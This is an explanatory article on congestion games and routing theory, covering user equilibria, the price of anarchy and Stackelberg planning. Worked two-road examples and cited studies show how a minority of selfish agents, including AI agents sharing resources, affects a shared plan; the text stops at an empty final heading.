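# How a minority of AI agents that ignores a shared plan affects the whole system

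## What is a shared plan, and what does it cost when everyone chooses for themselves?

A congestion game is a situation in which each option gets worse for its users as more agents choose it. Drivers choosing between two roads are in a congestion game, as are programs choosing between two servers, because each extra user slows the others. Each agent has a cost, such as its travel time, and the total cost is the sum of all agents' costs. A shared plan assigns every agent in the group to a route or resource. An agent is compliant if it follows its assignment and selfish if it ignores the plan and picks the option with the lowest cost to itself. The selfish share is the fraction of agents that are selfish.

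A plan in this sense can be a bad one, since a planner with stale data may send everybody to the same road. The planner may also be unable to enforce it. *Selfish Routing*, a set of lecture slides by Markakis, contrasts problems where a designer can write the rules of the game with the many settings where a designer can at most observe people's choices or recommend some.

People now give tasks to AI agents that have to share a resource with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives a codebase, a calendar and a budget as examples, and *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) adds charging slots, relay bandwidth and priority in traffic. Each agent works for its own user, so whoever draws up a plan for the whole group cannot assume that all of them will follow it.

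### A hundred vehicles and two roads

Suppose that 100 vehicles make the same trip every morning and can choose between two roads. The short road takes 10 + n/4 minutes and the long road takes 20 + n/4 minutes, where n is the number of vehicles on that road. The 10 and the 20 are the driving times on an empty road, and n/4 is the delay from congestion, since each additional vehicle adds a quarter of a minute to the trip of everyone on its road. A formula that gives the cost to each user, here in minutes, based on the number of users is called a cost function. Both of these are linear, meaning that they add a fixed part to a part proportional to the number of users.

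If all 100 vehicles take the short road, each trip takes 35 minutes and the total travel time is 3,500 minutes. This is unlikely to last, because a single vehicle that switched to the empty long road would arrive in just over 20 minutes. Others would follow for as long as the long road stayed faster.

They stop when the two roads take equally long. With n vehicles on the short road and 100 − n on the long one, that happens when

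10 + n/4 = 20 + (100 − n)/4,

which gives n = 70. Seventy vehicles use the short road, 30 use the long road, every trip takes 27.5 minutes, and the total is 2,750. A driver who now changes roads, in either direction, adds a quarter of a minute to the road they join and arrives later than before. This is a user equilibrium, a state in which no agent can lower its own cost by switching alone.

The idea is old in traffic research. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), Wardrop thought it likely that drivers would keep changing routes until none of them could arrive sooner by switching again. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), this assumes that drivers always want the fastest route and know how long the alternatives take. The textbook considers this reasonable for commuters, who repeat the same trip and learn from it, but a poor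 fit for a place full of tourists.

### The best possible plan

Wardrop set a different criterion beside the equilibrium, the lowest possible average journey time, and called it the most efficient. The assignment that meets it is the system optimum. In the example, the total cost with n vehicles on the short road is

n(10 + n/4) + (100 − n)(20 + (100 − n)/4) = 2,700 + (n − 60)²/2.

The squared term is zero at n = 60, so the best plan puts 60 vehicles on the short road and 40 on the long one, for a total of 2,700.

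| Vehicles on short / long road | Minutes on short road | Minutes on long road | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 35 | (empty) | 3,500 |
| 70 / 30 (user equilibrium) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 2,750 |
| 60 / 40 (system optimum) | 25 | 30 | 2,700 |
| 50 / 50 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 2,750 |

In these figures, splitting the traffic in half does no better than letting drivers choose for themselves. Sending everyone down the short road does much worse, so a vehicle that disobeyed that plan would help the others.

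Drivers do not find the 60/40 split on their own because each considers only their own travel time, not the delay they cause others. The marginal cost of a road is the total travel time that one more user adds, including this delay. On the short road, a vehicle spends 10 + n/4 minutes itself and adds a quarter of a minute to the trip of each of the n vehicles around it, so the marginal cost is 10 + n/2. On the long road, it is 20 + n/2. At the user equilibrium, the marginal cost is 45 minutes on the short road and 35 on the long one. Moving one vehicle from the short road to the long one would save the group nearly ten minutes, but its driver would gain nothing and so has no reason to move. At the 60/40 split, both marginal costs are 40 minutes, so moving a vehicle would no longer reduce the total.

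This also holds for networks with many more than two roads. In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2002) restate a result from the 1950s and 1960s that, under mild conditions on the cost functions, an assignment is optimal exactly when it would be an equilibrium among agents who minimized marginal cost instead of their own travel time. Marginal cost adds the delay an agent causes others to its own travel time, and Roughgarden and Tardos call this added term "conscientious".

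### Why 40 drivers would rather leave

The system optimum is not an equilibrium, because some drivers can save time by leaving the plan. Under the best plan, 60 vehicles take the short road and arrive in 25 minutes, while the other 40 need 30 minutes. Any of those 40 drivers can see that the short road is faster. If one of them switches, the short road carries 61 vehicles and that driver arrives in 25.25 minutes, saving 4.75 minutes.

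One driver's switch to the short road barely affects each of the others. The 60 drivers already on the short road lose a quarter of a minute each, 15 minutes in all. The 39 who remain on the long road gain a quarter of a minute each, or 9.75 minutes in all. After counting the switcher's own saving, total travel time rises by half a minute. The switcher saves nearly five minutes, while the net loss to the group is about a tenth as large and falls on other people. The common good therefore gives the first driver, at least, little reason to stay on the long road. The added travel time grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so later departures add more time than early ones.

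The plan also leaves the 40 vehicles on the long road worse off than they would be without it. Their trips take 30 minutes, compared with 27.5 at the user equilibrium. The other 60 vehicles save 150 minutes in total, partly at the expense of the 40, which lose 100. Rotating the assignments would fix this. If every vehicle takes the long road two days in five, its average trip is 27 minutes, half a minute shorter than at the equilibrium. But each vehicle would still have an incentive to ignore its assignment on long-road days, because doing so could save it 4.75 minutes.

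According to *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026), when cost functions are linear, the slowest route used in an optimal plan can take at most twice as long as the fastest route used for the same trip. At the optimum, all the routes in use for that trip have the same marginal cost. A route's marginal cost is never less than its travel time and, with linear costs, never more than twice its travel time. If one used route took more than twice as long as another, their marginal costs could not be equal. In the two-road example, the ratio is only 30 to 25.

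In some networks, a good plan also leaves no one worse off. The best-known example is Braess's paradox. In the version in *Transportation Network Analysis*, six vehicles divide evenly over two routes and each needs 83 minutes. Then a new link opens up a third route. One driver tries it and gets through in 81 minutes, a second follows, and the traffic settles into a new equilibrium in which all six need 92 minutes. A plan that kept everyone off the new link would save each driver nine minutes, but any one of them could save another two by breaking it.

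### How bad can it get?

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed dividing the total cost at the worst user equilibrium by the total cost at the system optimum. This ratio, now known as the price of anarchy, gives a single number for comparing networks. For the two roads it is 2,750/2,700, or about 1.02, so letting everyone choose for themselves raises the total cost by roughly 2 per cent. In Wardrop's made-up example with three routes, the advantage of the optimal assignment was also "not very great".

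Average travel time can be longer when drivers choose their own routes than when they follow a shared plan. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes x hours, where x is the fraction of the traffic using it. The second road is never slower than the first, so all the traffic ends up on it and everyone travels for an hour. A plan that split the traffic evenly would keep half the drivers at an hour and cut the other half to 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the average time without a plan to the average under the best plan, which here is 60/45, or 4/3. Two-road models like this go back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), Pigou was making a point about taxing industries with diminishing returns, and the model became the starting point for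 the study of traffic congestion only in the 1950s.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that with linear cost functions, the total cost at a user equilibrium is at most a third above the optimum, however many roads, origins and destinations the network has. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in their encyclopedia chapter *Wardrop Equilibria*, emphasize that the loss depends on the kind of cost function and not on the layout of the network, which is probably the most surprising part of the result.

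That theorem depends on travel times being linear. If the variable road takes x to the power p hours, then for large p it takes almost no time until it is nearly full. An optimal plan keeps a small fraction of the traffic off that road, and the average trip shrinks towards zero as p grows, while at the equilibrium everyone still takes an hour. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal travel time therefore has no upper limit. For the fourth power, which the textbook uses for ordinary roads, Roughgarden and Tardos's formula gives a worst case of about 2.15. They also prove that, however steeply travel times rise with traffic, the total travel time of selfish traffic never exceeds that of optimally routed traffic of twice the volume. Doubling the demand is a generous allowance, however, and the guarantee is of little use for a server or a road that is already close to its limit.

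The 4/3 bound also assumes that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. When a few agents of equal size must each put their whole load on one route, the worst case for linear delays rises to 2.5. The 4/3 bound still holds for the hundred vehicles, because they settle at the same 70/30 split as infinitely divisible traffic. A few AI agents that each submit a large share of a server's jobs might exceed it.

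Both bounds compare a population where everyone is selfish with one where everyone follows the best plan. They give no figure for a population where one agent in five is selfish, or where the plan itself is bad.

### What "ignoring the plan" can mean

Different kinds of behaviour can lead an agent to depart from the plan. Routing theory mostly studies selfish agents, which take whichever route is fastest for them, so a planner can predict their choices from the travel times.

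An agent can also disregard its assignment for unselfish reasons. An altruistic agent chooses its own route by marginal cost. At the 70/30 equilibrium, an altruistic driver on the short road would compare the marginal costs, 45 and 35, and move to the long road for no personal gain. If all 100 drivers reasoned this way, they would reach the 60/40 split without a planner.

Some agents fail to carry out a plan even though they neither prefer another route nor object to it. Language-model agents, AI systems that use a large language model to choose and act, do this more often than one might expect. Paliskara and colleagues gave 4 to 16 researchers an agent each, and the agents shared one overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all the jobs. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for the model Claude Sonnet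 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. This was neither disobedience, since nobody had assigned the agents shares of the budget, nor selfishness, since an idle agent leaves its own user's jobs undone.

Agents that choose for themselves do not always choose what is best for them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose repeatedly between two identical roads. After a message that named the emptier road and warned that others might switch to it, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto the same road and stayed there, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. A planner who expected those agents to take the quickest route would have sent the agents that follow the plan to the wrong road.

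## When does a selfish minority help, and when does it harm?

A selfish minority lowers the total cost when the shared plan is bad and raises it when the plan is good. *Futility of being selfish in optimized traffic* (Po, Yeung and Saad, 2021; first released as the preprint *The Futility of Being Selfish*, 2020) shows this by comparing two plans on the same networks, one that sends every vehicle along its shortest path and one that is the system optimum. It also finds that the size of the effect differs greatly between the two plans. The example of a hundred vehicles on two roads is enough to explain most of this.

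### Leaving a bad plan and leaving a good one

Suppose that a planner looks at the two roads only when they are empty and therefore sends all 100 vehicles down the short one. If s vehicles ignore the plan and take the long road, the short road takes 35 − s/4 minutes and the long road 20 + s/4. The total is

(100 − s)(35 − s/4) + s(20 + s/4) = 3,500 − 40s + s²/2.

If ten vehicles leave the plan, total travel time falls from 3,500 minutes to 3,150. If 40 leave, it falls to 2,700, the lowest possible, although nobody planned that split. Beyond 40, the total rises as the long road fills up. It is back at 3,500 when 80 leave, and it reaches 4,500 when all 100 do, because everyone is then on the long road, which is slower.

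Now suppose the plan is the system optimum, with 60 vehicles on the short road and 40 on the long one. If k of those 40 switch to the short road, the total is 2,700 + k²/2, which comes to 2,708 for four switches, 2,750 for ten and 3,500 for all 40.

The same share of selfish drivers causes fewer departures from the good plan than from the bad one. Every selfish driver wants to leave the bad plan, but under the good plan those assigned the short road already have the faster trip and stay. If the planner assigns roads at random, ten selfish drivers lead to ten departures from the bad plan but only about four from the good one.

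| Selfish share | Total if the plan is "everyone on the short road" | Total if the plan is the system optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,500 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 3,150 | 2,708 |
| 25% | 2,812.5 | 2,750 |
| 40% | 2,700 | 2,828 |
| 80% | 3,500 | 3,212 |
| 100% | 4,500 | 3,500 |

These totals assume that all the selfish drivers switch at once, each expecting everybody else to follow the plan. At a selfish share of 40 per cent, the bad plan does better than the good one because the 40 drivers who leave the short road happen to be exactly as many as the long road should carry. But a planner who knows roughly who will disobey can aim for such an outcome. In *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), recommendations that accounted for disobedience produced travel times within 2 per cent of those under perfect compliance.

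### Why the help is large and the harm small

The first vehicle to leave the bad plan saves the group 39.5 minutes, while the first to leave the good plan adds half a minute to the group's time.

The difference comes from marginal cost, the total travel time that one more vehicle adds. When all the traffic is on the short road, the marginal cost is 60 minutes there and 20 on the long road, so each of the first few vehicles to switch to the long road cuts total travel time by about 40 minutes. At the system optimum, the two marginal costs are equal, so moving the first few vehicles barely changes the total. The harm grows only as more vehicles deviate from the optimum and push the marginal costs apart.

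The help that early deviators give under a bad plan grows in proportion to their number (a first-order effect), while the harm they do under a good plan grows with the square of their number (a second-order effect). With a tenth as many deviators, the help falls by about 90 per cent and the harm by 99 per cent. A planner with a good plan can therefore tolerate a few selfish agents, at least on roads like these.

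On some networks the harm is also first-order. At an optimum, marginal costs are equal only across the routes that the plan uses. An unused route can have a higher marginal cost and still be faster for whoever takes it. This can happen only when the unused route shares links with routes that other drivers are using. If the routes are entirely separate, a driver on an empty road delays nobody, so the road's marginal cost equals its travel time.

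One example is the version of the Braess's paradox network in *Game Theoretical Analysis for Selfish Routing with Oblivious Users* (Kim, 2008). It has two routes, each with one narrow road and one wide road. A narrow road takes n/100 hours when n vehicles use it, and a wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other, and a shortcut that takes no time connects the two narrow roads.

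When 150 vehicles use this network, the best plan sends 75 along each route and none over the shortcut, and every trip takes 105 minutes. A driver who defects to the shortcut uses both narrow roads and finishes in 90.6 minutes, saving 14.4 minutes. But that driver also delays the 75 others on the second narrow road by 0.6 minutes each, or 45 minutes in all. The first defector therefore adds 30.6 minutes to the group's total travel time, about sixty times as much as on the two separate roads. Ten defectors, five from each route, add 330 minutes to the total, so the damage here is at first roughly proportional to the number of defectors.

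### The same comparison on random networks

Po and colleagues studied networks of 100 junctions, each linked to three others chosen at random. Every vehicle starts at a random junction and heads for the same destination. The main simulations used 10, 50 and 90 vehicles, or vehicle densities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 per junction. Each vehicle on a link incurs a cost equal to the number of vehicles on that link, so a link with I vehicles adds I² to the total cost.

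The planner chooses routes that minimize the sum of I^g over all links, where I is the number of vehicles on a link and the exponent g sets how heavily the plan penalizes crowding. With g = 1, the sum is the total number of links the vehicles travel, so the plan sends every vehicle along the shortest path regardless of traffic. With g = 2, the sum is the true total cost, so the plan is the system optimum.

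Some of the vehicles are selfish. Each selfish vehicle knows how many vehicles the plan puts on every link, assumes that all the others will comply, and takes the route with the lowest cost to itself. The selfish vehicles choose simultaneously and only once. Po and colleagues compared costs before and after these choices, averaging over 1,000 random networks.

They also derived the outcome from theory, using the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses. The first step is to remove one junction from the network. Because a sparse random network has only long loops, the junction's neighbours then hardly influence each other, and each can be treated as the end of a separate branch. For each branch, a function gives the lowest cost of delivering a given number of vehicles to the junction. Putting the junction back combines its neighbours' functions into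 the function for the next link. Repeating this calculation many times yields the planned traffic on a typical large network.

Po and colleagues added a second function, which gives the cost to one selfish vehicle of its own best route given the planned traffic. Together, the two functions give the probability that a selfish vehicle leaves or joins a link, depending on how busy the link is and how far it is from the destination. The theory then treats the selfish vehicles' moves as independent draws from those probabilities. It agrees well with the simulations for the optimal plan. For the shortest-path plan, it predicts the right pattern but the wrong share of selfish vehicles at which help turns into harm, probably because it uses averages and the traffic on individual links varies a lot.

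| Change against full compliance | Shortest-path plan | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Falls at small selfish shares, rises at large ones | Rises at every selfish share |
| Cost to compliant vehicles | Falls at every selfish share | Rises at every selfish share |
| Cost to selfish vehicles | Falls at small selfish shares, rises at large ones | Falls only at small selfish shares, mostly in light traffic |

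Under the shortest-path plan, some links are crowded and others empty. When a few selfish vehicles move to the empty links, they free up space for everyone who stays. When many move, they pick the same empty links and jam them, but the compliant vehicles still benefit because their own links are less crowded. The same happens in the two-road example when the plan assigns everyone to the short road. If s drivers leave it, the compliant drivers need 35 − s/4 minutes and the leavers need 20 + s/4 minutes. Once more than 60 drivers leave, the leavers take longer than the 35 minutes they would have needed if everyone had followed the plan.

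The optimal plan for the two roads shows the same pattern. When 10 per cent of drivers are selfish, they average 26 minutes instead of 27, and the compliant drivers average 27.2. Above 20 per cent, the selfish drivers are also worse off than if everyone had complied. Compliant drivers are worse off on average, but those on the long road gain a little when selfish drivers depart from the plan, and only those on the short road lose.

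In denser traffic, selfish vehicles stop gaining once they make up a smaller share of all vehicles. Under the shortest-path plan, when there are more vehicles, a smaller selfish share is enough to push both the total cost and the selfish vehicles' own cost above their levels under full compliance. Under the optimal plan, the share at which selfish vehicles stop gaining also falls with density, and they gain over a much narrower range of shares than under the shortest-path plan.

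Real plans will mostly lie between these two. Po and colleagues therefore held the selfish share at 10 per cent and varied the exponent g between 1 and 2 to find the point at which the minority stops helping and starts to harm. This point rises with traffic density. In heavy traffic, a plan has to give more weight to crowding before it spreads vehicles evenly, so defectors that harm a plan on a quiet network may still improve the same plan on a busy one.

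At worst, re-routing away from the shortest-path plan raised the total cost by roughly 300 per cent, while re-routing away from the optimum raised it by less than 1 per cent. The second figure is small largely because of the cost function, and probably does not carry over to ordinary roads. Costs in this model are proportional to traffic, with no fixed driving time. An extra vehicle therefore adds about twice as much to the group's cost as to its own driver's, whichever route it takes, so the route with the lowest cost for the driver is nearly always the best for the group as well. If traffic were infinitely divisible, a selfish driver would gain nothing by leaving the optimum. On the two roads, whose fixed driving times differ, the total cost rises by 30 per cent when every driver is selfish.

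Po and colleagues repeated the simulations on a map of the English highway network with 395 junctions, with London as the only destination, and averaged the results over 500 runs. Under each plan, the gains and losses from the earlier simulations appeared again. Re-routing from the optimum raised the total by at most about 2 per cent, while re-routing from the shortest-path plan raised it by as much as several hundred per cent. The simulations test whether the result holds on a network with a realistic shape, but they do not represent actual English traffic, because vehicles start at random junctions and every link counts the same regardless of length.

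### Replying to the plan or to the traffic

The steep losses at large selfish shares come more from how the selfish agents choose than from their selfishness. Suppose the selfish drivers on the two roads choose one after another, each seeing the current traffic. If everyone starts on the short road, 30 drivers leave and the rest prefer to stay. If they start from the system optimum, ten switch to the short road. Both sequences end at the user equilibrium, with a total of 2,750 minutes. Additional selfish drivers don't change this total, so selfishness adds at most 50 minutes to the good plan, or just under 2 per cent.

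Drivers who respond to the announced plan instead have no such stopping point. Each expects the empty long road to take just over 20 minutes, which would be true if nobody else switched. If 60 switch at once, the long road takes 35 minutes and they gain nothing. If all 100 switch, it takes 45. An overshoot can still help by chance. When between 30 and 50 drivers leave the bad plan together, total travel time is lower than at the user equilibrium, because the equilibrium puts too many vehicles on the short road.

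Traffic researchers have long made this distinction. *Route choice and advanced traveler information systems* (1996) proves that on a simple network of parallel roads, giving accurate information to more drivers cannot make traffic worse. Giving more drivers an estimate based on current travel times might make traffic worse, because the estimate leaves out what the other drivers are about to do.

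Whether selfish agents who keep revising their choices settle down depends on whether they move together and how current their information is. According to *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025), a finite number of vehicles making best replies can cycle through the same choices unless agents move one at a time and count their own effect on the traffic. In models where each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) notes that up-to-date cost information guarantees convergence to an equilibrium, while old information can produce lasting oscillations.

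Po and colleagues simulated up to 5,000 rounds in which a random fraction of the vehicles switched to the route that would have been best for them in the previous round. In one example with 14 vehicles, traffic reached an equilibrium by the ninth round when half of them re-routed at a time, but when all of them re-routed at once, it alternated between two patterns, each crowding the links that the other left empty.

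The larger simulations showed the same contrast. At a density of 0.1, nearly all runs settled, except when they started from shortest paths and 90 per cent of the vehicles re-routed in every round. At a density of 0.9, runs that started from shortest paths began failing to settle once more than about 10 per cent of vehicles re-routed at a time, while most runs that started from the optimum still settled. With few vehicles and a small fraction re-routing, the final total was close to the optimum under either starting plan. More runs kept fluctuating on the English highway map.

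Each round of these simulations draws a new random group of vehicles to re-route for their own benefit, so every vehicle eventually does so, and the plan only sets the starting routes. The fraction measures how many vehicles reconsider their routes at once. The simulations show that a fully selfish population can reach an equilibrium if its members change routes a few at a time. They are not evidence about a small selfish minority among agents that follow a plan.

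Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their agents read travel times from a bulletin board that is updated periodically. If agents always switch to a better route, traffic oscillates no matter how often the board is updated. If they switch with a probability that depends on how much time they would save, traffic converges to the equilibrium, as long as the updates are frequent enough. In the two-road example, if each of 100 selfish drivers left the crowded short road with a probability of 0.3, about 30 would switch, which would bring traffic close to the equilibrium in one step.

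Navigation apps lead many drivers to respond to the same forecast. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and varied the share of vehicles that followed routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. The other vehicles chose the fastest route, with random errors. The services based their recommendations on typical traffic for that time of day, so the recommendations did not change as more vehicles followed them.

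In heavy traffic, a small share of app users reduced carbon dioxide emissions in all three cities. At higher shares, the results differed by city. In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20 and 70 per cent of vehicles followed the app, depending on the service. With four of the six services, higher adoption eventually pushed emissions there above the level without any app, by 9.1 per cent for Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, by 19 to 22 per cent. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps moved traffic in Milan onto large roads with spare capacity, and in Rome onto roads that were already busy. The turning point in the two-road formula therefore also appears in realistic simulations, but a city with enough spare capacity may never reach it. Emissions also only partly reflect travel time.

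### Agents that take no notice of congestion

Compliant agents under a shortest-path plan behave like drivers who choose their route from a map and never check the traffic. Routing theorists call such agents oblivious users. Kim gives the example of internet data that follows a fixed table of distances between routers. Karakostas, Kim and colleagues (2011) published the theory in *On the degradation of performance for traffic networks with oblivious users*. Their theory differs from the model of Po and colleagues only in that selfish users respond to actual traffic, including other selfish users, and reach an equilibrium given the oblivious users' routes.

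For parallel roads with linear costs, Kim proves that the effect of selfish drivers depends on how many vehicles the shortest road would carry if all users were selfish. In the two-road example that number is 70. With fewer than 70 oblivious drivers, selfish drivers bring the short road up to 70 vehicles and the total travel time is 2,750 minutes, the same as if nobody were oblivious. With more than 70, every selfish driver takes the long road, and the total is 3,500 − 40s + s²/2, where s is the number of selfish drivers. A selfish share of 30 per cent therefore lowers the total as far as selfish drivers can, and a larger share does not raise it.

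Kim also derives a limit on how bad the total can get. If a is the oblivious share and there are enough oblivious users to drive the selfish ones off the shortest road, the total cost divided by the optimum is at most

(1 − a)U + a × max(1, a × r).

U is the network's price of anarchy. Calculating r means dividing the delay that one extra vehicle causes on the shortest road by the delay it causes on each road that the optimum uses, then adding up the results. An extra vehicle adds a quarter of a minute on each of the two roads, so r is 2. With 90 oblivious drivers, the limit is about 1.72, well above the actual ratio of 3,150/2,700, or 1.17.

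Unlike the limit of 4/3 for purely selfish traffic, this limit has no fixed ceiling, because r can be arbitrarily large. If the short road were a single-track lane on which every vehicle added ten minutes instead of a quarter of a minute, the map would still show it as the shorter road. If all 100 drivers took it, each would need 1,010 minutes, and the total travel time would be more than twenty times the optimum. Selfish agents avoid a jam that they can see, so a minority of them helps most where the plan is based only on distances.

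Selfish drivers can produce better traffic when they know slightly less about the roads. Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025), in *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, modelled selfish drivers on a large grid of fast roads that congest and slow roads that do not. The drivers were unsure which type each road was, so they planned their routes using a weighted average of the two possible travel times. A little uncertainty improved traffic by up to about 5 per cent, whatever the mixture of roads, but complete ignorance generally made it worse.

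The best result came when drivers gave a weight of one third to the wrong type of road. At that weight, their expected travel times ranked routes in almost the same order as marginal cost does, so their mistake steered them away from the fast roads about as much as concern for others would have. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2020), in *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing*, likewise find that selfish users tend to come closer to the optimum when they have less information about congestion. In both models, selfish traffic crowds the fast roads and ignorance reduces the crowding. Under a shortest-path plan the roles are reversed, because the compliant agents do the crowding.

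## Can a plan be designed to tolerate agents that ignore it?

On some networks, a plan can be designed to tolerate agents that ignore it. In the earlier comparisons, the optimal plan lost some of its advantage because it assigned selfish drivers to the long road, and they left it. A planner who expects this can assign the long road only to drivers who will take it and leave the short road to the selfish drivers, who would use it anyway.

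### Planning around the selfish reply

Researchers call this approach Stackelberg routing, after an economist's model of a market in which one firm moves first. The planner first fixes the routes of the compliant agents. The selfish agents treat that traffic as given and settle into a user equilibrium around it. The planner can predict this response, so it chooses the compliant routes that lead to the lowest total travel time across all agents. Swamy notes in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* that the method requires no money and no communication with the selfish agents.

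Suppose that c of the 100 vehicles on the two roads comply, and that the planner sends them all to the long road, up to a maximum of 40. The first 30 do not reduce the total travel time, because each takes the place of a selfish driver. Without a plan, 30 selfish drivers use the long road. If the planner sends 20 vehicles there, only ten selfish drivers join them, so the short road still carries 70 vehicles and the total is still 2,750 minutes.

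Once 30 vehicles comply, no selfish drivers remain on the long road, so each further compliant vehicle takes one off the short road. With c compliant vehicles, up to 40, the total travel time is 2,700 + (40 − c)²/2 minutes. With 35 it is 2,712.5, down by three quarters of the possible saving. With 40 it is 2,700, the system optimum. The 60 selfish drivers are then all on the short road, which takes 25 minutes compared with 30 on the long road, so none of them wants to switch. If more than 40 vehicles comply, the planner sends the extra ones down the short road, so the total stays at the optimum with any number of selfish vehicles up to 60.

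This calculation assumes that the planner knows how many vehicles will comply and how the others will choose their routes. The number that will comply may be hard to judge. As for the others, *Stackelberg* models assume that selfish agents always find the fastest route. The planner in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* instead learns from data how drivers respond to different kinds of recommendation.

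### Slowest routes first, or a scaled-down optimum

Roughgarden proved that finding the best Stackelberg assignment is NP-hard even for parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Planners therefore need simpler rules, and two have become standard. Both start by computing the system optimum as if everyone complied.

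Largest latency first (LLF) ranks the routes in that optimum from slowest to fastest. It fills the slowest route with compliant vehicles, up to the number the optimum puts there, then moves on to the next slowest until it runs out of compliant vehicles. This leaves the fast routes for selfish agents, who would choose them anyway.

SCALE multiplies the optimal traffic on each route by the share of vehicles that comply. If 40 per cent comply, they supply 40 per cent of each route's optimal traffic.

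On the two roads, LLF is the strategy just described. SCALE does much worse. With 40 compliant vehicles, it sends 24 to the short road and 16 to the long one. Of the 60 selfish drivers, 46 then take the short road and 14 take the long one, which restores the 70/30 split. SCALE has no effect until 75 vehicles comply, because it places fewer than 30 vehicles on the long road before then.

| Compliant vehicles | Total under LLF | Total under SCALE |
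|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 2,750 | 2,750 |
| 35 | 2,712.5 | 2,750 |
| 40 | 2,700 | 2,750 |
| 75 | 2,700 | 2,750 |
| 90 | 2,700 | 2,708 |
| 100 | 2,700 | 2,700 |

SCALE is also attractive because it gives compliant agents the same mix of fast and slow routes that the optimum would give everyone, and because it requires the same share of compliance from every origin and destination.

### Guarantees, and where they run out

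Roughgarden proved that on parallel roads, LLF keeps total travel time within 1/α times the optimum, where α is the compliant share, however travel times depend on traffic. Swamy gives a short proof. Let T be the travel time at the optimum on the fastest road where LLF places any compliant vehicles. Selfish drivers cannot have trips longer than T, because then that road and all the faster ones would carry more traffic than at the optimum, and there are not enough vehicles for that. The compliant vehicles' total travel time is at most the optimal total for all vehicles. Since every compliant vehicle's road takes at least T at the optimum, T is at most 1/α times the average optimal trip time. Adding the two groups' total travel times gives the bound.

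With linear costs the limit is 4/(3 + α), which is 1.18 at 40 per cent compliance and 1.33 when nobody complies. The gain can be far larger where travel times rise steeply. In the earlier example, one road always takes an hour and the other takes x to the power p hours, so selfish traffic takes an hour whatever p is. With p = 100, the optimum puts about 4.5 per cent of the traffic on the hour-long road, which cuts the average trip to just over three minutes. LLF needs only those 4.5 per cent to comply, because everyone else arrives in about 36 seconds and has no reason to change roads.

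Swamy extends the guarantee, in the slightly weaker form 1 + 1/α, to any network built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The Braess network can't be built this way because its shortcut connects two routes partway along.

No such guarantee holds for all networks. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer proved in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (2010) that for any compliant share below 100 per cent, there are networks on which every strategy for routing the compliant agents leaves total travel time arbitrarily far above the optimum.

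The construction resembles a highway divided into many stretches, all of which are used by through traffic. Next to each stretch is a group of local drivers, who can either take a local road that always needs an hour or detour over that one stretch of highway. A stretch takes no time when only through traffic is on it, but an hour when the whole local group joins. In a good plan, the local drivers stay off the highway. Selfish drivers use it because it is never slower for them than the local road, and they delay the through traffic at each stretch. The planner controls too few vehicles to keep all the groups off the highway, so the delay to through traffic grows in proportion to the number of stretches.

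When half the traffic complies, a highway of 100 stretches is enough to raise total travel time to at least eight times the optimum. When nine tenths comply, the same formula requires more than 3,000 stretches to guarantee that ratio. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but it is weak evidence against planning on a network of ordinary size where most agents comply. It also depends on travel times that jump from zero to an hour. If travel times instead grow linearly with traffic, the total is at most a third above the optimum even without a planner.

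For linear costs on any network, Swamy's formula bounds the total cost under SCALE at 1.28 times the optimum with 50 per cent compliance and 1.17 times with 80 per cent. Bonifaci and colleagues prove a tighter bound and show that SCALE comes within 12 per cent of the best strategy, which is NP-hard to find. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) derives a similar bound for centrally routed autonomous cars that share the roads with human drivers.

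One guarantee still holds on every network and for all the usual travel-time functions, if the planner prepares for more traffic than there is. Bonifaci and colleagues multiply the demand by 1 + √(1 − α), where α is the compliant share of traffic, compute the optimal traffic flow for that larger demand, and scale it down to the number of compliant vehicles. The total travel time of all vehicles then never exceeds the optimal total for the larger demand. The factor is 2 with no compliance, which is the doubling result of Roughgarden and Tardos, 1.71 with half the traffic compliant, and 1.1 with 99 per cent compliant.

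The highway example also applies to altruistic agents, since the routes they choose are one possible plan. If even a small fixed fraction of agents is entirely selfish, altruism among the rest cannot keep the total delay within a fixed multiple of the optimum on every network. Bonifaci and colleagues contrast this with a result by Chen and Kempe, in which every agent considers the average delay as well as its own, and all agents give the average the same weight. If that weight is one half, the total is at most twice the optimum on any network, for a broad class of cost functions. In the worst case, then, a network does better when every agent is moderately altruistic than when most are completely altruistic and the rest are selfish.

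### How many agents have to comply?

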